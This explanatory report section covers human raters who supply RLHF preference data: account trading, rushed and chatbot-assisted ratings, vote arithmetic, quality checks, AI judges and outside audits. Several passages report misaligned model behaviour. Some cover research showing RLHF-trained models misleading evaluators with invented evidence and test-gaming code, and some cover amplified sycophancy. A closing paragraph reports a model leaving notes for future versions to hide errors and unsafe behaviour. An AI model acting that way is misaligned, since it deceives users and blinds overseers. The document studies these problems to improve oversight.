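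Two reporters tested the market from both sides. In the first test, they posed as a Spanish resident called Bartolome. A man with a Kenyan phone number, "Felix", offered to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name, using a service that made his connection appear to come from a Spanish home. He claimed to get ten false accounts ready for work every day. Outlier sent a text message to Bartolome's phone and asked for a photo of his identity document. The reporters stopped there, so they never learned whether the account would have passed the check.

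Bartolome also tried to buy an account. He paid $70, then $30 for extra software, and the seller then demanded another $50. He never received the account, so at least some of the trade is a scam on buyers.

In the second test, the reporters posed as a Romanian account holder, "Tudor", and offered taskers 40% of the earnings. Six people in Kenya replied. One showed Tudor a Canadian account and said that he had used it the week before and its owner had let him keep half the pay. Another sent images of work on an Italian account, with dates, project names and the IP address he had used. A third said that he managed a team of taskers, but that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and he did not know why.

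Outlier would not say whether it could be sure that the people who sign up are the ones who do the work. It said in a statement that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates accounts flagged for suspicious activity. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany told AlgorithmWatch that the company had become stricter. The 40 blocked accounts also suggest this, if the man was telling the truth.

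The two tests show that people openly offer and seek accounts, and that some taskers have convincing evidence that they used them. The tests do not measure how many ratings come from such accounts. Ratings from a borrowed account are not necessarily bad. The man with the Canadian account said that platforms suspend people for poor work, so a tasker who has paid for access has a good reason to be careful.

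The trade in rater accounts does damage in two other ways. If a developer recruits raters in Spain to find out what Spanish users consider offensive, an answer from Nairobi doesn't tell it that, however conscientious the rater. And if one team works through 40 accounts, the developer may think it has three independent opinions on a pair of responses when all three came from that team. *A Penny for Your Prompts* found hints of teams running several accounts on Mechanical Turk, where 40.8% of respondents came from closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific.

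### Why raters hurry

Raters mostly blame their working conditions, especially the time they are allowed. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes Victoria, a communications specialist who rated for a leading AI developer through a vendor. Soon after she started, the developer sharply cut the time allowed for each task. She received nothing for tasks that ran over, so she earned more by guessing within the limit than by judging carefully and exceeding it. The project's workforce tripled in the same period. New tasks disappeared within seconds, and Victoria went from billing twenty hours a week to billing three hours in her last two weeks.

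She spent much of the remaining time refreshing her screen, unpaid, hoping a task would appear. Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time like this. A rater who has waited an hour for a task has a strong incentive to finish it fast and look for the next one.

In May 2023, a contract worker for the vendor Appen wrote to the US Congress that the pace imposed on him and his colleagues would make the chatbot Bard "faulty" and "dangerous", according to the technology news site Slashdot. This was one worker's prediction, and he had an interest in slower work. But according to Inc., another vendor's work on Bard was receiving large amounts of spam at the time.

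Unclear instructions make matters worse, because even a careful rater can fail a review if she doesn't know what the reviewer wants. Some of Victoria's team leaders put "No DMs!" on their profiles. Her colleagues worried openly that they would lose the job if they missed a midnight change to the rubric or received one poor mark. Carol used a chatbot because she had the same fear. If a firm dismisses raters at the first error, they may ask fewer honest questions and submit more machine-written answers.

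Some raters also judge subjects they do not know. According to a Guardian article republished in Casilli (2025), *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, raters on Google's products deal with fields as varied as medicine, architecture and astrophysics. Scale's work for Google often required an advanced degree that contributors did not have. A rater who doesn't know enough medicine to choose between two medical answers can still see which is longer, better organised or more confidently worded, and will probably choose on that basis.

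Low pay also comes up in these accounts. Alice told New Scientist that companies wanting good data should offer good contracts instead of starvation wages and projects that end without warning. But low pay cannot be the whole explanation, because Mercor, which says it pays $111 an hour on average, still dismisses people for using AI. The contractor who sent Cox the termination letter complained that the work brought no joy and no sense of contributing to society.

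### Why a vendor might pass weak work on

Suppose a developer pays $10 for each rating and the vendor pays the rater $6. A reviewer at the vendor finds a rating that is plainly a guess. If the vendor throws it away and buys another, it spends $12 to earn $10, but if it delivers the guess and the developer does not notice, it keeps $4.

If the developer only refuses to pay for the bad ratings it catches, the vendor makes more money by delivering a guessed rating than by replacing it, unless the developer catches more than 60% of bad ratings. If being caught also cost the vendor $50 in future business, a 10% chance of being caught would be enough to make it replace the rating. Vendors rarely publish their contracts, so the real figures are unknown, but the example shows why a developer's willingness to change vendors matters more than its refusal to pay for individual bad ratings.

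A vendor can also avoid the loss by refusing to pay the rater for rejected work. A rejection then only delays the vendor, while the rater bears the loss, even when the instructions were unclear or the reviewer was wrong.

Vendors have a strong incentive to skip checks on new recruits, because each check slows recruitment and large projects go to vendors that can supply thousands of people within days. A former contributor told Inc. that Scale "just hired everybody who could breathe." AlgorithmWatch attributes the trade in accounts partly to the automated sign-up that lets platforms grow so fast.

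Vendors do enforce some rules strictly. One of Cox's contractors said that using AI was "pretty much the one thing" that would get a person removed at once, possibly because a client may recognise machine-written text and the vendor would be embarrassed to have tolerated it. A client can't spot a careless choice between two answers in the same way, because the choice contains no writing.

### Random and reversed votes in a reward model

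What careless votes do to a model depends on whether they point in the same direction. Random votes are the easiest to work out. Take the man who has stopped his blood-pressure tablets, and suppose that careful raters choose Answer B, which sends him to his doctor, 90% of the time. The gap r_B − r_A that the reward model learns from this share is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share choosing B divided by the share choosing A:

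ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

Now suppose that 30% of raters choose at random. Half of them pick B by luck, so the share choosing B becomes

0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.78

and the gap falls to ln(0.78 / 0.22) = 1.27. If the same 30% instead judge carefully and then deliberately report the opposite, B gets 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.66 of the votes, and the gap falls to 0.66. The last column of the table gives the chance that A wins if the developer collects three votes and goes with the majority.

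| Raters | Share choosing B | Gap the reward model learns | Chance that A wins a vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 90% | 2.20 | 3% |
| 30% choose at random | 78% | 1.27 | 12% |
| 30% reverse their choice | 66% | 0.66 | 27% |

B stays ahead in every row. Random voting only pulls the share towards 50%, so it can't reverse the order however many raters do it. Deliberate reversal changes the order once more than half the raters take part. A rater who reverses every choice does as much damage as two who choose at random, so 30% reversal and 60% random voting both produce a share of 66%.

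This supports the saboteur's doubts about having much influence. If one rater in 300 reversed every choice, the share for B would fall from 90% to about 89.7%. The effect would be larger if the saboteur's ratings were concentrated on a small project, where there might be few other raters to outvote the saboteur.

The developer can make up for random votes by buying more of them. If 30% of raters choose at random, a majority of nine votes is about as reliable as a majority of three careful ones. If 30% reverse their votes instead, reaching the same reliability takes more than thirty votes. Both figures assume that the votes are independent. If one person controls several of the accounts, the developer pays for the extra votes and gains nothing.

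Random voting weakens the clearest judgements most. Suppose Answer A told the man to double his dose whenever he felt dizzy, and every careful rater rejected it. If 30% of raters chose at random, B would get only 85% of the votes, so the reward model could not learn a score gap larger than 1.73 and would treat A as only moderately worse than B.

Whether a smaller gap changes the finished model depends on how hard the developer trains on it. In a common form of the last training step, the developer rewards high scores but penalises the main model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Training then multiplies the odds of B over A by

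e^((r_B − r_A) / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model began by giving the two answers equally often and β is 1, it ends up giving B 90% of the time with careful raters and 78% with the random ones. If β is 0.2, it gives B more than 99% of the time in both cases. Harder training thus recovers most of what random votes took away, provided there were enough ratings for the true preference to emerge. With few ratings, some irrelevant feature will win by chance, and harder training will exaggerate that too.

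### Errors that raters share

Hurried people usually take shortcuts rather than choose at random, and people in the same position tend to take the same ones. If 90% of raters favour the longer answer because length looks like effort, the reward model learns a gap of 2.20 in favour of length. It learned the same gap from careful raters who favoured the better medical advice, so nobody can tell the two cases apart from the votes alone. Unusually high disagreement between raters can reveal random voting, but not a shared shortcut, because the shortcut makes raters agree.

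Shared errors can also reverse the ranking of two answers when only a minority of raters make them. Suppose that, in a closer pair, careful raters choose B 60% of the time, but 30% of raters paste both answers into the same chatbot, which picks A. B's share falls to 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42, so the reward model now scores A higher. If the same 30% had chosen at random, B would have kept 57%. Raters' use of AI may therefore do more harm than random clicking, even where a chatbot is more accurate than a bored human on the average question.

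Errors can spread further when developers train automated raters on human ratings. According to Slashdot, internal documents seen by WIRED appear to show that GlobalLogic, a Google vendor, was using its raters to train a system to rate answers automatically. If such a system learned a shortcut from human raters, the shortcut would affect every answer it rated, even after those raters had left.

### Training a model to satisfy its raters

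Once a reward model has learned people's shortcuts, the main model can get higher reward by exploiting them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this happens with ordinary training and no intention to deceive. They compared small language models before and after RLHF on questions with known answers, and had people judge whether the models were right.

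In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, then chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models. One had learned from people who judged such arguments without a time limit, and the other from public votes on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots.

The other task was writing computer programs. In a pilot study, evaluators usually tried a program on two or three simple cases. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human approval. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, which averaged 34 per program.

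They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading task, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge the programs. Each group judged the models' answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Judges had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. A correct judgement earned $3 instead of $1.50 on the reading task, and up to $9 for a program.

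| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Share of judgements that were wrong, before and after | Share of wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from judges of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up by 18.3 points |

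The models' actual correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training with the first reward model, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of the reading questions, compared with about half for random guessing. The trained models learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers and to keep their arguments consistent. Their programs passed the tests evaluators were likely to write, contained fewer of the usual mistakes and were harder to read.

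As far as anyone can tell, none of these evaluators was cutting corners. They had passed a trial and were paid more for correct answers, but they still did worse. Three minutes is not enough to read several thousand words, so they had to search the passage for a few relevant lines or trust the model's argument. A developer that gives raters too little time risks the same result, even if its raters are honest.

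The time limit applied to the people who judged the finished models, so the experiment does not prove that hurried ratings caused the problem. The first reward model had learned from people with unlimited time, and training on it produced the largest rise in errors. The models were also far weaker than those of 2026. They may have learned to persuade because they could not get the answers right, and a more capable model might answer correctly more easily. On questions it could not answer, however, training would still reward it for being persuasive, and it would be better at arguing.

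### Flattery

People tend to prefer answers that agree with them. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that answers matching the user's views were more likely to be chosen in existing preference data. They also observed sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in several commercial chatbots. A sycophantic model would congratulate a man for stopping his tablets. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users.

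Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model more sycophantic. It depends on how the reward model scores the answers the main model gives before RLHF. If answers that endorse the user's belief score higher on average than those that don't, training at first pushes the main model towards endorsement, and if they score lower, away from it. Shapira and colleagues also derived the conditions under which a bias in the raters' choices creates such a difference in scores. In their computational experiments, such differences were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

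The formula with β shows how training can turn a mild preference among raters into a much stronger one in the model. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the answer that congratulates the man, which gives it an advantage of ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41. If the model gave the two answers equally often before training and β is 0.2, it congratulates him 88% of the time after training. The hard training that recovers a true preference from random votes also amplifies a slight bias that raters share.

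*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* applies the same reasoning to bias caused by a rater's state. The reward model learns this bias too, and training can then amplify it. For example, if fatigue makes raters more inclined to accept a confident answer, long shifts would make the model sound more confident. Hiring more raters on the same shifts would not help, because their votes would be biased in the same direction.

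Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with the user. They calculated the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from increasing while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible. This correction requires developers to recognise when an answer endorses the user's belief. They can do this for flattery, which researchers have studied for years, but they cannot penalise a shortcut by raters that nobody has noticed.

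## How can a developer catch careless or dishonest rating?

To tell a careful vote from a careless one, a developer has to compare the vote with something else, such as a known answer, other people's votes on the same pair, or a reviewer's opinion.

### Gold items

A developer can give raters gold items, which are hidden test comparisons where the better answer is already known. A rater who reads both answers will nearly always choose the better one, while a rater who guesses will choose it half the time.

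A rater who guesses at random will sometimes pass a short test. Suppose the developer hides ten two-way gold items among a rater's tasks and requires at least eight correct answers. Ten guesses can turn out in 1,024 equally likely ways, of which 45 contain eight correct answers, 10 contain nine and 1 contains ten. A guesser therefore passes in 56 of the 1,024 cases, or about 5.5% of the time.

A careful rater who gets 90% of gold items right will score below eight, and so fail the same test, 7% of the time. With twenty items and a pass mark of sixteen, only 0.6% of guessers pass and 4% of careful raters fail, but the developer pays for twenty ratings that give it no information about its model. Gold items also often miss raters who skip only some of the work. Someone who reads half the pairs and guesses the rest gets about 70% right, and passes the ten-item test 38% of the time.

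These figures assume a rater's accuracy is fixed, but a rater who knows about the test can adjust her effort to it. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models a company that inspects n of a rater's answers and pays a bonus if her estimated quality is high enough. In ordinary statistics, the chance of a wrong verdict would fall exponentially as n grew. When the rater responds to the bonus, the test's error shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so raising n from 100 to 400 cuts it by only a little more than half.

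The same paper derives two requirements for a good gold item: its answer should be nearly certain, and it should look like ordinary work. In experiments with preference data, items that met both requirements revealed raters' behaviour better than a common survey check that tells people to give a particular response.

In practice the two requirements conflict. A pair with an obvious winner stands out among close calls, so a rater can learn to slow down for it and guess at the rest. Raters can also share the items they recognise, and many already belong to chat channels with hundreds of colleagues. Once a set of gold items has circulated, raters who have seen it can pass the test without reading the other items. The developer has to keep replacing the gold items, and someone it trusts has to write and answer each new one.

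A cheaper check is to compare a rater's judgments with her own earlier ones. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calls this self-consistency monitoring and studies it alongside checks by experts. A developer might show a rater the same pair of answers twice, a week apart, reversing their order the second time. A rater who guesses will contradict herself half the time, but this check won't catch one who always picks the longer answer, because her choices will be consistent.

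### Several raters for the same pair

When a developer doesn't know the correct answer, it can ask several people to rate the same pair and use the majority's answer. If each of three raters is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is then right 89.6% of the time. Five such raters would raise that to 94.2%, and enough of them would bring it as close to 100% as the developer wanted.

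The gain shrinks when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose that on one pair in ten, every rater falls for a confidently worded falsehood. If each rater is still right 80% of the time overall, a majority of three is now right 86.9% of the time, and adding more raters can't raise that above 90%. If the raters share all their mistakes, the majority is no better than a single rater.

Majority voting also gives a guesser's vote the same weight as an expert's. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the right answers and the raters' accuracy together, without any known answers. The calculation goes round in a loop:

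1. Take the majority vote on each item as its provisional answer.
2. Compare each rater's votes with the provisional answers to estimate how often she is right, separately for each kind of answer.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters who did well in step 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

In the simplest case, a vote from a rater who is right with probability p multiplies the odds that her answer is right by p/(1 − p). A rater who is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds by 19, and one who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. If the better rater prefers B and two of the weaker ones prefer A, the odds in favor of B are 19 / (1.5 × 1.5), or about 8.4 to 1. B is then 89% likely to be right, although it lost the vote.

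A developer can catch a rater who marks every answer as harmless by estimating her accuracy separately on harmless and harmful answers. She will be right about all the harmless ones and wrong about all the harmful ones, so her votes carry no information and get no weight.

This method can fail because it identifies accurate raters by their agreement with other raters. If one person controls three of the five accounts that rate a batch, those three win every vote, and the calculation will score them as nearly perfect and the two honest raters as poor. *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (2018) works out an extreme case for a related statistical method. If every worker gives the same answer to each of M tasks, that method estimates each worker's accuracy as (M + 2)/(M + 3), or about 99% for a hundred tasks.

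The paper's system treats it as a warning sign when the workers look almost perfect and nearly all the answers are identical, and it sets everyone's score to zero. This should catch raters who always press the same button, but not those who paste their tasks into the same chatbot, because their answers will vary from task to task and still agree with each other.

A developer can look for signs that raters copied their answers from a chatbot by putting the same questions to a chatbot. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, measure how far two raters agree beyond what the chatbot's answers would explain. Suppose a chatbot misses the flattery in 20 replies out of 100. Two careful raters will both notice it in most of those 20, while two raters who copied the chatbot will show no agreement beyond what its answers explain.

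The method doesn't need text, so unlike a detector of machine writing, it works on multiple-choice ratings. Zhang and colleagues found that it reliably detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourced data. However, the developer needs answers from models similar to the ones its raters use.

### When carelessness stops paying

Catching a careless rater deters others only if being caught costs enough. Let s be the value of the effort a rater saves by being careless on one task, c the chance that someone checks the task, d the chance that the check reveals the carelessness, and L what the rater loses if caught. Carelessness gains the rater s and costs her c × d × L on average, so it does not pay when

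c × d × L ≥ s

Suppose a rater saves $12 worth of effort by being careless on a task that pays $25. If a rater who is caught loses only the $25, the chance of being caught must be at least 12/25, or 48%, to cancel the gain from carelessness. Reviewers who recognise 60% of the careless work they look at would have to check 80% of all tasks. If the rater would instead lose future work worth $600, the chance need only be 12/600, or 2%, and the same reviewers could check one task in thirty.

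Large penalties also hurt careful raters when reviewers make mistakes. If f is the chance that a check wrongly condemns careful work, the condition becomes c × (d − f) × L ≥ s. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, reviewers in the example must check one task in twenty. Careful raters then lose an average of 0.05 × 0.20 × $600 = $6 per task to false accusations, which is almost a quarter of their pay. Some would leave, and others might turn to a chatbot out of fear, as Carol did.

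Traded accounts weaken the penalty by giving a dismissed rater a way back. The AlgorithmWatch reporters paid $100 for an account that never arrived. If a seller delivered at that price, a dismissed rater would lose the task's $25 plus $100 for the new account. The joint chance would then have to rise from 2% to nearly 10%. A person who runs forty accounts has even less to fear, because he can do the careless work on the ones he values least.

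A vendor that keeps quiet about misconduct also weakens the penalty. If it acts on only one case in five because replacing the ratings costs money, the combined chance of being checked and found out must again be 10% instead of 2%. The penalty is weaker too if a dismissed rater can move to another vendor that doesn't know about the dismissal. If he can earn $500 of the lost $600 there, he loses only $100.

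The developer can do its own back-checks instead of relying on the vendor's honesty. In a back-check, someone independent rates a sample of the finished work again. Other fields check professional auditors in a similar way. But when the rating is subjective, a back-check gives only a second opinion, and the developer still has to decide what a disagreement means.

### Paying raters to agree

Economists and computer scientists have designed payment schemes for situations where nobody can look up the right answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 of them. The simplest pays people when their answers match. Von Ahn and Dabbish introduced it in 2004 in a computer game that showed two players the same picture and rewarded them for typing the same label.

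Rewarding people for matching each other's answers discourages them from using knowledge that others may lack. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. A rater who spots a subtle medical error would have the same reason to ignore it.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed peer prediction, which pays a rater according to how well her answer predicts another rater's. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies are flattering, and careful raters classify each reply correctly 80% of the time. A rater who finds a reply flattering should expect another careful rater to say the same with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The developer therefore treats her answer "flattering" as a 68% forecast that the other rater will say "flattering", and "fine" as a 32% forecast, then pays her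 by a formula that rewards accurate forecasts. If the other raters are honest, she earns most by being honest too. But the developer has to know in advance how common flattery is and how accurate its raters are.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec (2004) devised independently, does not need that knowledge. Each rater gives an answer and estimates how many others will give each answer. Raters earn money for accurate estimates and for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so someone who finds a reply flattering should expect "flattering" to be more common than others predict. The original version needs a large group for every question. Later versions work with as few as two people but are usually more complex.

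Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, concentrated on getting raters to make an effort. Their scheme pays for agreement but subtracts the agreement that the two raters' habits would produce by chance. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give a more general version:

payment = (1 if the two raters agree, otherwise 0) − Σ F₁(s) × F₂(s)

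F₁(s) and F₂(s) are the shares of other items on which each rater gave the answer s, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which half the replies are flattering and careful raters are right 80% of the time.

| What both raters do | Average payment at $1 per agreement | Average payment after subtracting chance agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each reply carefully | $0.68 | $0.18 |
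| Guess | $0.50 | $0 |
| Always answer "fine" | $1.00 | $0 |
| Call the longer half of the replies "flattering" | $1.00 | $0.50 |

Under simple agreement payments, raters earn the most by always saying "fine". Subtracting the agreement expected by chance removes that reward, but two raters who both judge by length still earn more than two who read the text. Gao and colleagues proved that when raters can all see an easy cue, such as length or formatting, no payment scheme based only on their reports can guarantee that careful, honest work earns the most, unless its designer knows in advance how the ratings should be distributed. Raters don't need to conspire, since hurried people often choose the same cue separately.

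### What people do under these schemes

Gao, Mao and colleagues tested a form of peer prediction in *Trick or Treat*, using nearly 2,000 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Players imagined being children who had each secretly received a sweet from the same house, either M&M's or gummy bears. Each player then claimed to have one or the other, and their pay depended on how their claim compared with other players' claims. With one set of payments, three players could expect a bonus of $0.91 each if they were all honest, but each would receive $1.50 if all three always claimed M&M's.

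The players could not talk but saw a summary of one another's earlier claims. Over twenty rounds, the share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, while only about 5% of games ended with everyone being honest. In another version with four players, identical claims paid only $0.15, compared with $0.50 for honesty. Hardly any games settled on identical claims, and none settled on honesty.

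A separate group received a flat $0.90 whatever they claimed, and two-thirds of them told the truth throughout. This is weak evidence for paying raters a flat rate, because the players already knew which sweet they had, so telling the truth took no effort. A rater has to read two long answers before she has anything honest to report, and flat pay gives her no reason to read them. The people on flat pay also played alone, with nobody to imitate. The experiment is better evidence that repeatedly paying people for agreement teaches them to coordinate.

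Lehmann describes a more encouraging 2021 result from Karger and colleagues, who asked 1,284 people to make forecasts. Those paid for matching the predictions of a separate group of skilled forecasters were more accurate than those on flat pay and nearly as accurate as those paid according to what happened. They may have tried to find the truth because they assumed the skilled forecasters would find it. This method is closer to testing raters against a trusted panel than to having them predict one another.

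In most experiments on the Bayesian truth serum, researchers told participants that honest answers would earn them more but never explained the formula, so the experiments tested only the effect of saying so. Saying so works surprisingly well. In one study, people who had to hand over the money donated 44% of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would donate 77%. A third group also answered hypothetically, but after researchers told them that truthful answers would earn them more, they said they would donate 47%.

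Lehmann warns that the claim may be false, because it holds only if everyone else is honest and the theory's other assumptions are met. People who discover this may stop trusting instructions. A rater who works on the same project for months and compares earnings with colleagues is much more likely to find out than a survey respondent. Lehmann concludes that the evidence does not yet justify using these schemes in business or policy.

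For a developer that can afford some expert ratings, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend a simpler arrangement than peer prediction. The developer pays raters for agreeing with a trusted rating on a random sample of items and pays a fixed amount for the rest. The researchers proved that this needs fewer trusted ratings than any of the peer-prediction schemes their proof covered. They had expected the opposite, because peer prediction also draws on what other raters report. Since a rater's pay doesn't depend on her colleagues' ratings, she gains nothing by coordinating with them. Two of the researchers had already used such a system for three years in a large class where students graded each other's work.

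### What reviewers on OpenAI projects look for

People still do much of the checking by reading raters' work and forming an impression of it. Cox obtained internal instructions for reviewers on OpenAI projects, whose job includes catching raters who use AI. The instructions forbid AI detectors such as GPTZero on the grounds that the detectors are unreliable. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even to correct their grammar or translate a comment.

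They look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast completion. They must judge the overall pattern rather than rely on one clue, and they must not tell raters why they suspect AI, because raters who know the signs can hide them.

The ban on detectors makes sense when the penalty is dismissal. Suppose one submission in ten is machine-written, and a detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the honest ones. In a thousand submissions, it would flag 90 of each, so half the accusations would be false. A reviewer can consider more than the text, such as how a rater's style has changed or how long she took, but nobody has published how often reviewers are right.

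One contractor told Cox that people often post examples in Slack channels and ask whether AI wrote them, and that the answer is usually yes. But reviewers only post examples that already look suspicious, and their colleagues' agreement doesn't prove that AI wrote the text.

Keeping the signs secret protects the check, as hiding gold items does, but it makes false accusations harder to answer, because a rater who simply writes fast and often uses dashes can't explain herself if nobody tells her what looked wrong.

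### When raters honestly disagree

Some of these methods treat disagreement as a fault, so a developer that uses them may punish raters for their honest opinions. Suppose 30% of the public finds a certain kind of joke offensive, and the developer recruits raters to match. If it ranks them by how often they agree with a randomly chosen colleague, an honest rater in the minority will score 30%, below both someone who guesses at random (50%) and someone who always gives the expected majority view (70%).

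Whether this is a problem depends on which of Coyne's three roles the rater has. If raters are extending the designers' judgement, disagreeing with the designers is a mistake. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. They wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

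When raters supply evidence, whether their disagreement can suggest careless or dishonest rating depends on the question. If the developer asks whether a stated dose of medicine is correct, disagreement means somebody is wrong, so measuring agreement is a reasonable check. Disagreement is part of the answer when the developer asks what a community finds offensive. Other raters might have the authority to settle a question, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy, and dismissing them for dissent would remove the reason for consulting them.

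The objection therefore holds for jokes and politics but not for medical doses. Coyne recommends separating these kinds of questions and choosing different raters, instructions and checks for each. He notes that instructions often don't specify a rater's role. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but it was unclear whether they should apply company policy, the community's standards or their own. He suggests this may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

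Low agreement can have other causes too. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They trace problems to five sources: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. Each calls for a different response. Replacing the raters might reduce errors, but it will not help if the instructions are ambiguous or the item doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. Harvey and colleagues also warn that high agreement does not show that ratings are valid.

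Even when every opinion is legitimate, as when raters represent the public, a developer can check whether they read the answers before rating them. It can ask raters what an answer said, show them the same pair again later, or look for ratings made in a few seconds. According to Coyne, Anthropic's researchers also separated disagreement from poor work in 2022. They let raters decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmless and did not remove people for disagreeing, but they banned a small number whose work was very poor.

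### AI models as raters and reviewers

An AI model does not get tired or rush through paid tasks, and it costs far less than a person. Coyne describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model ranks the answers instead of people. Early studies found that it did about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better. But *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists several systematic faults in AI raters, including sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers. According to the paper, most systems either treat the AI's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections.

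Errors that the AI rater shares with the model it rates are harder to notice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' true accuracy with the accuracy that other models assigned them as judges. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the same provider. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, which limits how far a developer can rely on an older model to assess a better one.

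Adding more AI judges helps less than it appears to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. A standard formula converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide less information than five independent ones. Using different suppliers does not solve the problem, because the most accurate judges' errors were even more closely correlated, including across suppliers. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored these shared errors.

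A different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative to language models for scoring work against a rubric. Even at a high-effort setting and with instructions meant to prevent a known fault, the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

The paper leaves open why this happened. Some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters or conventions missing from the rubric. The study covered only two decision models, so the result may not hold for others. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a second AI judge will catch what the first one missed, and it supports OpenAI's ban on reviewers using AI.

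If the developer knows how often a judge errs, it can correct the total even when it cannot tell which verdicts are wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds a judge's rates of true and false approval into its estimates. In the simplest version of this idea, suppose a judge approves 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If it approves 69% of a model's answers, the true share of good answers is

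(0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.70

The correction fails if the error rates change from one model to the next. Suppose the judge and a new model come from the same family and share many mistakes, so that the judge approves 50% of the new model's bad answers. If 70% of the new model's answers are good, the judge will approve 78% of all its answers, and a developer using the old error rates will estimate that 83% are good. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* therefore recommends measuring error rates separately for each pairing of judge and model, using questions with known answers. For a subjective quality such as flattery, someone other than the judge has to supply those answers, so the developer still has to pay people to read carefully.

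## What can outside evaluators see, and what may they publish?

Outside evaluators can judge only what the developer shows them, and they may not be allowed to publish everything they find. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that most outside assessments relied on public information and on products anyone could use. Developers that granted deeper access usually did so through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. Evaluators and developers have since described many of those terms, which vary in how much an evaluator sees and even more in what the developer can cut from the evaluator's report.

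### What a finished model does not show

A developer can let an evaluator question a finished model for weeks without revealing how the model came to behave as it does. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found the model had begun leaving instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator with only the finished model might never provoke that behaviour, but with the training records they could see when it began and what the training was rewarding at the time. They could also look for signs that later training had removed the behaviour or only made it harder to notice.

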